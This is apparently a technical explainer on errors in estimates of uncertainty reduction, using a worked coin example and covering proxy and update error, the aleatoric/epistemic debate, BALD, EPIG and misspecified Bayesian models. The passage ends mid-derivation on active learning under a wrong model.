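# Approximation error in uncertainty estimates: proxies for the data-generating process and approximate model updating

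## What an uncertainty estimate targets and the two approximations used to compute it

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that estimates how wrong a prediction might be. Examples include a weather service's 70 per cent chance of rain and the probability of disease that hospital software assigns to each scan. Some systems also estimate how much their uncertainty would shrink with more data. Engineers use those estimates to choose which examples experts should label next, or to decide whether collecting more data is worth the cost.

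To calculate the value of more data exactly, designers would need to know what data the world will supply and run the system's full learning procedure on every dataset that might arrive. They can rarely do either, so they approximate both. They generate imaginary data from a proxy, most often the system's own model, and replace the full learning procedure with a calculation that takes less computation. Each approximation introduces an error, and an example with a single coin is enough to show both.

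### Beliefs about a coin

Suppose ten tosses of a coin produce nine heads. The coin's bias, the share of heads it would give over a very long run, is unknown. One common approach describes this ignorance with probabilities read as degrees of belief. *It's all in your head* (2026) takes the view that probabilities always express what someone may reasonably believe given what they know, even when the event is truly random. Someone who knew only that the bias was 0.5 should assign 0.5 to heads on the next toss, while someone who has only seen the ten tosses has to work out what probability to assign. For a machine, "belief" is shorthand for the probabilities it currently assigns.

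The calculation starts from a *prior*, which describes beliefs about the bias before any tosses. An even prior treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data under each possible bias. A coin with bias θ produces a particular sequence of nine heads and one tail with probability θ⁹(1 − θ). *Bayes' rule* multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it totals one. The result is the *posterior*, the beliefs that follow from the prior and the data together. With the even prior, the posterior peaks at 0.9 and has a mean of 10/12, or about 0.83. The mean is slightly less extreme than the raw frequency because the prior still has some influence. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to the more realistic problem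 of predicting how often an AI system will succeed on a benchmark from at most 31 observed outcomes.

The rescaling takes one line of algebra for the coin, but for most models it requires an integral that nobody can solve in practice. According to the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), this is why practitioners use approximate posteriors.

*Variance* and *entropy* both measure how spread out a set of beliefs is. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. With a uniform prior, a posterior mean of μ and n tosses, the formulas of Ergun and colleagues give a variance of μ(1 − μ)/(n + 3) for the bias, which is 0.0107 for the coin. The variance of the next toss, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is μ(1 − μ), or 0.139. Entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome. For the next toss it is 0.45 with natural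 logarithms, compared with 0.69 for a toss believed to be fifty-fifty.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) calls uncertainty about the coin's bias inference uncertainty and uncertainty about the next toss predictive uncertainty. We can toss the coin again and compare the result with the prediction, but we never observe the bias itself.

Two more terms describe whether stated uncertainty can be trusted. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events that a system gives a probability of 0.83 should happen about 83 per cent of the time. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside a stated interval. The coin's posterior puts 90 per cent of its probability between about 0.64 and 0.97, an interval that misses the true value if the coin is fair. This is unlikely but possible, since a fair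 coin gives exactly nine heads in ten tosses about once in a hundred attempts. Ergun and colleagues warn about their own intervals that a narrow posterior does not guarantee coverage in the world.

### Uncertainty as the loss a system expects

Variance and entropy give different numbers for the same beliefs, and dozens of other measures exist. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of measure should follow from the decision a prediction is used for. They draw on work in decision theory, notably by Morris DeGroot in 1962 and Philip Dawid in 1998.

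Let z be the unknown quantity and p_n(z) the predictive model, the probabilities a system assigns to z after n observations. Any learning method may produce p_n, including ones that have nothing to do with Bayes' rule. Let a be an action and ℓ(a, z) the loss from taking it when the truth is z. The best action, by the system's own lights, is the one with the smallest average loss under p_n. *Predictive uncertainty* is that smallest average loss:

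h[p_n(z)] = minimum over a of the average of ℓ(a, z), with z drawn from p_n.

Squared loss turns this into variance:

If z is drawn from p_n, the average of (a − z)² is smallest when a is the mean of p_n. The expected loss is then the variance of p_n.

Log loss turns it into entropy. Here the action is a whole probability distribution, and the loss is −log a(z):

When z is drawn from p_n, the distribution a that minimises the average of −log a(z) is p_n. Its expected loss is the average of −log p_n(z), which is the entropy of p_n.

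Other losses give less familiar measures. In one example, Bickford Smith and colleagues multiply the squared error by z when z is positive and by zero otherwise. Under that loss, beliefs that lie entirely below zero have zero uncertainty, however wide they are, because the loss there is always zero.

Predictive uncertainty describes the system's beliefs. It can differ widely from the system's actual error and from the noise in the world, though people often read it as a measure of one or the other. Suppose the coin is fair and the system predicts 0.83 under squared loss. Its predictive uncertainty is 0.139, while the variance of the real tosses is 0.25. The prediction's actual average squared error is 0.361, which is the 0.25 variance plus 0.111 for being wrong about the bias (the square of one third, the distance from 0.5 to 0.83). The system's expected loss is therefore less than half its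 actual average loss.

People mix the three up for an understandable reason. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that when a model is built to imitate the distribution it will be tested on, its predictive uncertainty is its best guess, as scored by squared error, of its own average loss. But the guess depends only on the model, and nothing guarantees that it is accurate. They conclude that judging whether to trust a model requires checking it against real outcomes.

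### What more data would do

When m new observations arrive, the system updates its predictive model from p_n to p_{n+m}, and its uncertainty changes from h[p_n] to h[p_{n+m}]. Uncertainty can fall or rise. If the coin's eleventh toss lands heads, the variance of the next prediction falls from 0.139 to 0.130. If it lands tails, the variance rises to 0.178, because the surprising outcome moves the prediction back towards one half.

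To say in advance how much the data will help, one has to average over the data that might come. The *true expected uncertainty reduction* is

EUR_true(m) = h[p_n(z)] − E_real( h[p_{n+m}(z)] ),

where E_real means the average over m new observations from the data-generating process, the real mechanism that will produce them. This quantity depends on the loss, on the learning method and on how someone collects the data. A system that learns only from easy cases and one that seeks out hard cases can start with identical beliefs and have different reductions ahead of them. Learning methods with random steps in them fit too: Bickford Smith and colleagues simply count the random seed as part of the data.

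As m goes to infinity, the formula splits current uncertainty into a part that more data would remove and a part that would remain. This split is well defined, but people make decisions with finite data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues advise practitioners to focus on finite m.

Even for finite m the true figure is usually out of reach. Nobody can sample in advance from the real process, so a proxy takes its place: the system's current model, a separate simulator or past records. The update is the other obstacle. Suppose a team wants to rank 1,000 candidate examples and imagines 100 possible outcomes for each. Using the real learning method would mean retraining the system 100,000 times. The team therefore substitutes some cheaper q_{n+m} for p_{n+m}, very often by pretending that the system follows Bayes' rule when it does not. The computable estimate is

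EUR_est(m) = h[p_n(z)] − E_proxy( h[q_{n+m}(z)] ).

Several standard tools for choosing data are special cases of this estimate. With log loss and exact Bayesian updating, the estimate is the expected information gain, which is called the BALD score when the target is the model's parameters.

### Splitting the error

Subtract the true reduction from the estimate. The current uncertainty h[p_n] appears in both and cancels, which leaves

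EUR_est − EUR_true = E_real( h[p_{n+m}] ) − E_proxy( h[q_{n+m}] ).

The two averages differ in the data and in the update at once. To separate the two changes, add and subtract a mixed term, the average over proxy data of the uncertainty after the real update:

EUR_est − EUR_true = { E_real( h[p_{n+m}] ) − E_proxy( h[p_{n+m}] ) } + { E_proxy( h[p_{n+m}] ) − E_proxy( h[q_{n+m}] ) }.

The difference in the first pair of braces is the *proxy error*, which comes from changing only the data, and the difference in the second is the *update error*, which comes from changing only the update. The identity is exact and requires no assumptions about the model.

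The coin example isolates proxy error because its system can apply Bayes' rule exactly, so the update error is zero. The target is a toss after the m new ones, the loss is squared, and the real coin is fair. The system simulates future tosses from its own beliefs, which centre on 0.83. The figures below are rounded.

| New tosses (m) | Estimated reduction | True expected reduction | Proxy error |
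|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | −0.0150 | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 0.0049 | −0.0729 | 0.0777 |
| 100 | 0.0095 | −0.1078 | 0.1174 |
| Unlimited | 0.0107 | −0.1111 | 0.1218 |

The estimate has the wrong sign in every row. In each, the estimated change is a small fall in uncertainty, but real tosses will on average raise uncertainty from 0.139 towards the fair coin's 0.25. More accurate arithmetic would not fix this. When a system simulates data from its own beliefs and updates by Bayes' rule, its updated beliefs average out to its current ones, so expected uncertainty cannot rise. The estimated reduction is therefore never negative, and it cannot be used to detect that the system is overconfident.

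The same thing happens outside toy problems. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) trained neural networks on a two-class problem with known probabilities, repeating each run 100 times. Networks trained on few examples were overconfident, and their predictions were far from the true probabilities. With more training data, the predictions moved closer to the true probabilities and the networks' uncertainty increased.

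Proxy error can also make the estimate too low. If the coin's real bias is 0.95, ten more tosses will reduce the variance of a later prediction by 0.039 on average, about eight times the estimated 0.005. The proxy error is exactly zero when averaged over all possible biases, weighted by their posterior probability. The estimate is therefore a sensible guess for someone who trusts the posterior, though it can be far off for a particular coin.

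Update error arises when the calculation uses a shortcut to update beliefs. If the target is instead the coin's bias, uncertainty is the variance of the posterior, and the true expected reduction from ten new tosses of the fair coin is 0.0015. Exact updating on simulated tosses gives an estimate of 0.0049, a proxy error of 0.0034. A shortcut that counts every new toss twice narrows beliefs too fast and raises the estimate to 0.0068, so an update error of 0.0019 adds to the proxy error. A shortcut that gives each new toss half its proper weight lowers the estimate to 0.0031. Its update error of −0.0018 cancels about half of the proxy error, so the estimate is closer to the truth than the one from exact updating. Somebody who then replaced this shortcut with exact updating would make the estimate worse, and might wrongly blame the better update.

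The error could also be split by inserting the average over real data after the approximate update, instead of the average over proxy data after the real update. The total stays the same but the shares change. For the shortcut that counts tosses twice, the update error becomes 0.0024 instead of 0.0019 and the proxy error 0.0029 instead of 0.0034. Because the two replacements interact, the percentage of the error attributed to either one depends on the order in which they are made.

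### Why longer horizons are harder

Bickford Smith and colleagues expect both mismatches to be greater for larger m. On the data side, a wrong model's errors can build up over a longer simulation, because each simulated observation updates the beliefs that generate the next. The coin's posterior gives a probability of only 0.6 per cent to a bias of one half or less, so almost every simulated sequence of tosses settles on a coin that favours heads. This hardly shows in one simulated toss, but over a hundred tosses nearly all the simulated sequences look different from what a fair coin will do.

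For the approximate update, p_{n+m} and q_{n+m} start from the same beliefs, and a single observation usually changes both only slightly. As observations accumulate, the approximation has to account for a larger change. A network retrained from scratch on a much larger dataset may form beliefs that a small adjustment to its current ones would never produce.

This tendency does not always hold, and it depends on the target. When the target is the bias, the coin's proxy error is 0.0011 for one toss, 0.0034 for ten and 0.0010 for a hundred, and it vanishes in the limit. With enough tosses, real or simulated, uncertainty about the bias falls to zero. Simulated tosses would make the system certain of the wrong bias, but h measures only how certain it is. When the target is a later toss, the uncertainty that remains depends on the coin, and the proxy error keeps growing with the number of tosses.

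### The dispute over "aleatoric" and "epistemic"

Most of the literature uses other terms for this, dividing uncertainty into an *aleatoric* part, which comes from randomness in the world and can't be removed by more data, and an *epistemic* part, which comes from ignorance and can. The usual formulas split a prediction's variance or entropy into these two parts. For variance, the aleatoric part is the average of the outcome's variance under each possible setting of the model. The epistemic part is the remainder, which measures how much the predictions differ between settings. For the coin after nine heads in ten tosses, the variance of 0.139 divides into 0.128 aleatoric and 0.011 epistemic.

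Bickford Smith and colleagues reject this as the thing to estimate because two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", are used for many quantities. Writers use "aleatoric" for the uncertainty a model would keep after unlimited data, the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, and the averaged term in the formula. At least two of these differ in the coin example, where a fair coin's tosses have a variance of 0.25 but the formula's aleatoric term is 0.128. The formula's epistemic term, 0.011, is the model's own estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove (0.0107 in the last row of the table). The true figure was −0.111. Calling 0.011 "the reducible uncertainty" therefore presents an estimate, with all its proxy error, as the quantity it estimates.

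Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, sharpens this objection by proving that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is inconsistent with its usual definition as reducible uncertainty. Suppose every training example comes from region A, where outcomes are fair coin flips. A hidden switch has no effect in region A but fixes the outcome in region B. For a prediction in region B, the usual measure counts all of the uncertainty as epistemic, because anyone who knew the switch's position would have none. Yet no amount of data from region A would reveal the switch's position, while a single observation from region B would. Young accepts that the definition can be saved by taking "reducible" to mean reducible by some data or other, but reducibility then depends on which data one is able to collect.

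Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, find that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even for a single coin. If a learner has concluded that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement among the remaining candidates, but close to its minimum when defined as the number of remaining candidates. They also report that in one benchmark of twelve methods, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. These correlations don't necessarily mean that the methods fail to separate the two. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the true quantities may themselves be correlated, for instance when a model makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous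 inputs. In that case, a good estimator should show a high correlation.

The case for keeping the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" starts from the fact that their careful defenders never claimed the distinction was absolute. In the standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) say that a change of context can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other, and they endorse an earlier view from engineering that the terms make sense only "within the confines of a model of analysis". For example, a coin toss is random to someone who sees only the coin and largely predictable to someone who knows its position and spin. Alamri and colleagues report that Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction on these grounds, arguing that it is sound once the modelling setup is explicit and that the alleged failures come from particular formulas.

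The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are also useful shorthand for deciding what data to collect. According to *JUCAL* (2026), as a practical rule, more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more measurements per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty. If a blood test cannot distinguish two diseases, a hospital will gain little from another ten thousand blood tests but may gain a lot from adding a scan. Physicists have a further reason to keep the distinction, because for them aleatoric uncertainty is a real feature of the world in at least some cases. Haußmann and colleagues accept that a die roll is random only relative to a coarse model, but note that in standard quantum mechanics the randomness of radioactive decay is part of physical law, and no richer model would remove it.

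A third option is to keep a label but tie it to one quantity. Paplhám and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as regret, the extra loss a predictor has compared with the best possible predictor. They scored fourteen methods on how well each identified regret and on more common test tasks, such as spotting unfamiliar inputs. Some methods near the top on one criterion were at the bottom on another. They advise anyone who reports epistemic uncertainty to state the decision it is meant to support, which is close to the starting point of Bickford Smith and colleagues.

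The two camps therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both hold that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the setup, but they differ on whether having two terms for uncertainty helps people remember that. Alamri and colleagues suggest asking which resource would reduce the uncertainty. In one of their experiments, networks with only one or two hidden units predicted more uncertainty than there really was, even with 20,000 training examples. An analyst following the usual definition would have attributed the excess to noise in the data, but widening the network removed it.

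The old labels seem good enough for deciding whether to buy more samples or better measurements. But the objection is persuasive when a system will act on the number, because "epistemic uncertainty is 0.011" doesn't specify where the new data will come from, how much of it will arrive or how the system will learn from it. In the coin example, those omissions were enough to get the sign wrong.

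## Using the model's own simulated data in place of real data

Proxy error arises even when some setting of the model's parameters matches the data-generating process exactly and the system applies Bayes' rule without approximation. The system simulates future data from its current beliefs, and a small dataset can leave those beliefs far from the truth. Models that cannot match the data-generating process and retraining that departs from the assumed update add further errors.

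### The coin calculation

The coin meets both conditions, because the even prior covers every possible bias. After nine heads in ten tosses, the posterior for its bias is Beta(10, 2). Each new head adds one to the first number, a, and each new tail adds one to the second, b. The probability of heads on the next toss is a/(a + b), so the predictive variance is (10/12)(2/12), or about 0.139, as found earlier.

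Unlimited tosses would reveal θ and leave only the variance of a toss with a known bias, θ(1 − θ). The system does not know θ, so it averages over its beliefs:

average of θ(1 − θ) = ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1)) = 20/156 = 0.128.

The estimated reduction is therefore 0.139 − 0.128 = 0.011. If the coin's real chance of heads is 0.95, the remaining variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the real reduction is 0.091, more than eight times the estimate.

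For a single toss, heads would change the beliefs to Beta(11, 2), with a predictive variance of 22/169 = 0.1302. Tails would change them to Beta(10, 3), with a variance of 30/169 = 0.1775. The system weights these two outcomes by its own probabilities and the world weights them by the real ones:

- simulated toss: (10/12)(0.1302) + (2/12)(0.1775) = 0.1381, a reduction of 0.0008;
- real toss: (0.95)(0.1302) + (0.05)(0.1775) = 0.1325, a reduction of 0.0063.

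The two reductions differ only in their weights. The gap between them is (0.95 − 0.833) × (0.1775 − 0.1302) = 0.0055, which is the error in the predicted chance of heads multiplied by the difference between the values for tails and heads. A coin with a bias of 0.95 gives exactly nine heads in ten tosses about 32 per cent of the time, so the gap does not depend on a rare result.

The estimate can also be too high. Before any tosses, the uniform prior gives heads a probability of one half, so the predictive variance is 0.25. The average of θ(1 − θ) under that prior is 1/6, so the system estimates that unlimited tosses would reduce the variance by 0.083, or a third. If the coin is fair, they won't reduce it at all, because a fair coin's tosses have a variance of 0.25 even when θ is known exactly.

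| Beliefs | Real chance of heads | New tosses | Estimated reduction | Real expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 2) | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0063 |
| Beta(10, 2) | 0.95 | Unlimited | 0.0107 | 0.0914 |
| Beta(1, 1), the even prior | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |
| Beta(1, 1), the even prior | 0.5 | Unlimited | 0.0833 | 0 |

In the third row the estimate is exact, because the first toss reduces the variance to 2/9 whichever way it lands. The fair coin's predictive variance starts at 0.25. On average it is 0.028 lower after one toss and 0.031 lower after two, and then it climbs back to 0.25. The early fall is real, but it happens because the system treats one or two random results as evidence of a pattern.

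### Right on average, with no guarantee for one coin

Both long-run estimates are *Bayes estimators*, because their errors average to zero over the system's own beliefs. A Bayes estimator is the guess with the smallest average loss under one's own beliefs. For squared error, that guess is the average of the unknown quantity under those beliefs. After nine heads in ten tosses, the real long-run reduction for a coin with bias θ is 0.139 − θ(1 − θ), which averages 0.0107 over Beta(10, 2).

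Under the same beliefs, the real reduction varies widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.061, nearly six times the estimate. It ranges from −0.111 for a fair coin to 0.139 for a coin that always lands the same way. The 0.95 coin's reduction of 0.091 is only 1.3 standard deviations above the average.

Suppose a mint makes coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone tosses each coin ten times and keeps those that give nine heads. The estimate would be right on average over the kept coins. If the mint made only fair coins, the estimate would be wrong by 0.122 for every coin kept. The calculation is the same in both cases, so it can't show which mint a coin came from. Whether the estimate is the best guess also depends on how guesses are scored. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that absolute error would call for the median instead of the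 average.

### One score with two targets

With log loss in place of squared loss, the same subtraction gives the BALD score. The name stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, and active learning means letting an algorithm choose which examples people should label. For a candidate example x with unknown label y,

BALD(x) = H[p(y | x)] − average over θ of H[p(y | x, θ)],

where H is entropy and θ now stands for all the model's parameters. The score is high when the overall prediction is uncertain although each plausible parameter setting makes a confident one, so that the settings must disagree. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues introduced the name in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) gives the simplest contrast with plain entropy: if every candidate model predicts 50/50, the entropy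 is one bit, its maximum for two outcomes, but BALD is zero.

For the coin after ten tosses, the total entropy is 0.451, the average conditional entropy is 0.412 and BALD is 0.038 (in natural logarithms). The 0.038 can be read as an estimate of how far predictive entropy would fall after unlimited data. Because a label carries as much information about the parameters as they carry about the label, 0.038 is also the expected fall in entropy about θ after one more observation. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, BALD is a Bayes estimator of both quantities. The long-run reading requires the data to narrow the model down to a single parameter setting, while the one-step reading requires independent observations from a fixed source that the model is meant to imitate.

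The two real quantities can differ greatly. For the coin with a bias of 0.95, predictive entropy will eventually fall from 0.451 to 0.199, a drop of 0.252. One real toss will reduce the entropy of the beliefs about the bias by 0.064 on average. BALD's value of 0.038 is about 40 per cent below the one-step gain and 85 per cent below the long-run fall.

### How large the two errors are in experiments

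Bickford Smith and colleagues measured both errors in two settings where they knew the true data-generating process. In the first, the data were tosses of a fair coin and the model put a Beta distribution on the bias. In the second, the data came from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the model had to learn both the mean and the variance. Both models are *conjugate*, meaning that the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior, which makes exact Bayesian updating possible. The researchers drew datasets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, computed BALD on each, and recorded its squared distance from the long-run fall in predictive entropy and from the one-step gain about the parameters under real data. They averaged the results over 50 random seeds.

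BALD was closer to the one-step gain than to the long-run fall. Both errors shrank as the datasets grew and the model's predictions approached the real data-generating process, as expected if the errors come entirely from simulating future data badly.

With a uniform prior and one toss of a fair coin, BALD is 0.137. In the long run, entropy actually rises by 0.057, while the actual one-step gain is 0.085. BALD's squared error is 0.037 for the long-run change and 0.0026 for the one-step gain, so the long-run error is about 14 times larger.

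Neural networks show a similar long-run failure, though less cleanly. In *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, first on 10 examples and then on 10,000. With three common ways of approximating the posterior, the larger dataset removed much of the uncertainty that had been estimated as irreducible after 10 examples. With a fourth, the Laplace approximation, the supposedly irreducible part grew on many test images. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* points out that, in a task where the labels are nearly always clear, assuming that all the uncertainty would vanish would have been more accurate than using BALD. Proxy error is only part of the discrepancy, because these networks use approximate posteriors.

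### Why BALD still chooses better training data than entropy

If all the uncertainty would eventually vanish, current predictive entropy is a good estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. In the active-learning comparisons that Bickford Smith and colleagues report, BALD was usually a worse estimate of this reduction than predictive entropy, but choosing examples to label by BALD produced more accurate models than choosing those with the highest entropy.

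They suggest that the long-run reduction is the wrong thing to estimate. An active-learning system usually acquires a label or a small batch, retrains and chooses again, so the gain from the next step matters more than the gain from unlimited data, and BALD tracks the one-step gain better. This fits the method's history. According to *BatchBALD* (2019), BALD was meant for acquiring one example at a time and retraining immediately, although later users often acquired the top-scoring examples as a batch because retraining deep networks is slow.

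The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The coin and normal-distribution experiments don't involve choosing between examples, and Bickford Smith and colleagues say they do not claim that the result holds in general. The two errors are also in estimates of different quantities, entropy about parameters and entropy about predictions, so one error is smaller partly because the quantity being estimated is smaller.

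An estimate can also have the wrong magnitude and still rank the candidates well, which is all that choosing between them requires. Suppose a system can toss either the Beta(10, 2) coin or a second coin that has given equal numbers of heads and tails in about 2,000 tosses. The second coin has the higher entropy, 0.693 against 0.451, but another toss of it would teach the system almost nothing. Its BALD score is only about 0.0003, against 0.038 for the first coin, so choosing by BALD sensibly selects the first. This explains BALD's advantage over entropy when some labels are close to random. It explains less on clean data such as handwritten digits, where few examples are inherently ambiguous.

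Paplhám and colleagues give stronger support for the idea that long-run reducibility is the wrong target. They used image datasets in which several people had labelled each picture, so they could calculate a model's regret (its excess loss over the best possible predictor) on every candidate image instead of estimating it. Choosing images to label by this true regret did about as well as random choice, or worse, on most of eight image collections, though it beat random choice on a set of face photographs labelled with guessed ages. On both the eight collections and the face photographs, ordinary scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally chose more useful images to label than regret did. Regret measures the model's excess loss on one image, but the value of a label depends on how it changes the retrained model's predictions on all images.

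### Information about predictions instead of parameters

BALD's one-step target also has a weakness, because it counts all information about parameters equally. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A model must learn a curve, and under its prior the curve's heights at distant points are almost unrelated. The only predictions of interest lie between 0 and 1, but the model receives M measurements taken at M, 2M and so on up to M². Each measurement provides about 0.35 units of information about the curve near that point, so BALD grows without limit as M increases, while the information about the predictions of interest falls to zero.

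Their alternative is the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG. It requires a target distribution, which describes the inputs the model will have to predict. For a random target input x* with unknown label y*,

EPIG(x) = average over x* and y of ( H[p(y* | x*)] − H[p(y* | x*, x, y)] ).

The calculation updates the model on each possible label for the candidate and measures the average drop in the entropy of its predictions on target inputs. For classification, the system can avoid these updates. It draws K parameter settings from the posterior, uses them to estimate the joint probability of the candidate's label and the target's label, and measures how far the two labels are from independent. With M target inputs, the computation grows with M × K, whereas BALD's grows only with K.

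EPIG can never exceed BALD when labels are independent given the parameters, as they are in most such models. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth prove this by showing that BALD minus EPIG equals the information the candidate's label would still give about the parameters if the target's label were already known, which cannot be negative. For the coin, with a later toss as the target, EPIG is 0.0028 and BALD is 0.038, because a toss gives much more information about the bias than about any single later toss. Young derives a similar subtraction for models in which some dependence between labels remains given the parameters, and there the net value of an observation can be negative.

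EPIG's practical advantage over BALD is largest when the pool of unlabelled examples contains many irrelevant ones. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues tested both methods on a two-class problem with two-dimensional inputs, a pool of 100,000 examples and a budget of 50 labels. Across 100 runs, BALD did much worse than random choice, while EPIG performed well. BALD kept selecting points at the extremes of the input space, and a larger pool contains more of them. On three standard classification datasets, EPIG matched or beat BALD with both random forests and neural networks. On handwritten digits, its advantage was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s and the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG also worked well when the researchers simply used the pool as the target distribution.

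Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth then used both scores with networks that had already learned general features from unlabelled images, so only a small final part had to be trained on labels. On digits, BALD clearly beat random choice in two of four configurations. EPIG beat random choice more consistently, and also did so on a harder task of sorting photographs into eleven broad classes.

EPIG assumes that predictions should be judged by log loss. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, derive the corresponding score for any loss and show how to compute it efficiently for a broad family that includes squared error and losses that penalise some mistakes more than others. In their regression and classification experiments, matching the score to the loss reduced that loss on test data. The one-toss estimate of 0.0008 for the coin is an example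 of the squared-error score.

These scores all average over labels simulated from the model's current beliefs, so none of them removes the proxy error. For the coin with a bias of 0.95, the real expected fall in the entropy of a later toss after one observation is 0.0157, more than five times the EPIG estimate. The error should matter most when labels are few, and the results in *When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) are consistent with this. The paper computes a version of EPIG for tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that predict from a table of labelled rows without further training. These models take in simulated and real labels the same way, as new rows in the table, so the simulated update is almost exactly the real one.

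Frey compared selection rules on twenty classification datasets, labelling ten rows at a time up to 100. For the first few dozen labels, the best approach was to spread them over the range of inputs, ignoring the model's uncertainty. Prediction-oriented rules did better once about 5 per cent of the pool had labels, and at 100 labels the EPIG version beat the best earlier rule on 15 of the 20 datasets. Frey attributes the change to the model's predictions becoming informative. The comparison cannot show how much of the EPIG rule's early weakness comes from poor simulated labels, because the rule also scores each of the ten rows in a batch as if it were the only one, and so may choose several rows that provide the same information.

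## Models that cannot match reality and records that do not represent it

The coin's proxy error fades as the system learns from more real tosses, because some setting of its model matches the coin. Proxy error is permanent when no setting of a model's parameters matches the data-generating process, which is called *misspecification*, or when a system learns from past records that differ from the cases it will be used on.

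### A normal model with the wrong variance

Suppose a sensor's readings follow a normal distribution with a variance of 4, and an engineer estimates their mean using a normal model with an assumed variance of 1. With a nearly flat prior, the posterior for the mean after n readings is centred on their average and has a variance of 1/n. The engineer's 95 per cent interval is the average plus or minus 1.96/√n.

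The average of n readings has a variance of 4/n, so it is typically twice as far from the true mean as the model implies. The model's 95 per cent interval for the true mean extends only 0.98 real standard deviations on each side of the average, so it covers the true mean 67 per cent of the time. Because n cancels, the coverage is the same after ten readings and after ten million. The engineer's 95 per cent interval for the next reading also has 67 per cent coverage.

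The engineer cannot detect the mistake from the formula for expected uncertainty reduction. The posterior variance depends only on the number of readings, so the engineer can forecast exactly that ten more readings after the first ten will cut it from 0.1 to 0.05. But the average's real squared error is four times larger and falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the engineer underestimates both the current error and the benefit of more readings. Alamri and colleagues call the discrepancy between a model and reality "grounding" and point out that calculating it generally requires knowing the truth.

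### Where a misspecified posterior settles

Because Bayes' rule multiplies in the probability of each new observation, the setting with the highest average log probability on real data wins in the long run. This is also the setting with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the data-generating process:

KL(real, model) = average over real data of log( real probability / model probability ).

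*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that, under certain conditions on the prior and the model, the posterior concentrates near the settings that minimise this divergence, even if the minimum is above zero. For the sensor, the divergence is 0.81 + (μ − true mean)²/2, where μ is the model's mean. The posterior therefore concentrates at the correct mean, but the 0.81 caused by the wrong variance remains.

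The posterior often concentrates on something less useful. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) fits a straight line to noisy data from a sine wave. As the data increase from 15 points to 50 and then 250, the uncertainty band tightens around a line that does not follow the curve.

The width of the posterior has its own problem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that a misspecified posterior still approaches a normal shape as data accumulate, but that intervals taken from it do not have the coverage they state. The *sandwich covariance* gives the right width. With a single parameter, the variance it assigns to the estimate is

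J / (H² n),

where H is the average curvature of the log-likelihood and J is the variance of its slope across real observations. The curvature measures how sharply the model distinguishes between nearby settings, and the slope's variance measures how much real observations disagree about which way to move. In a correct model J equals H, and the formula reduces to the usual posterior variance, 1/(Hn). For the sensor, H is 1 and J is 4, so the formula gives 4/n, which restores 95 per cent coverage for the mean.

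Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, shows that the correction also improves decisions. Replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has the sandwich covariance, centred on the setting that makes the data most probable, generally lowers the average loss in large samples. But the correction applies only to inferences about the best available setting, so the engineer who adopts it will still predict the next reading with a variance close to 1.

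More careful computation does not help either, because even the exact posterior concentrates around the wrong value. Wang and Blei prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that variational Bayes, a common method that approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, centres on the same divergence-minimising value.

### Choosing data with a wrong model

A system that chooses its own data uses its model twice, once to select the data and once to learn from them. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse what this does to prediction error. Let f* be the real relation between input and output, f̄ the best approximation the model allows, and f̂ the relation the system has learned. Averaging over the inputs on which the system will be tested,

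average (f̂ − f*)² = average (f̄ − f*)² + average (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄).

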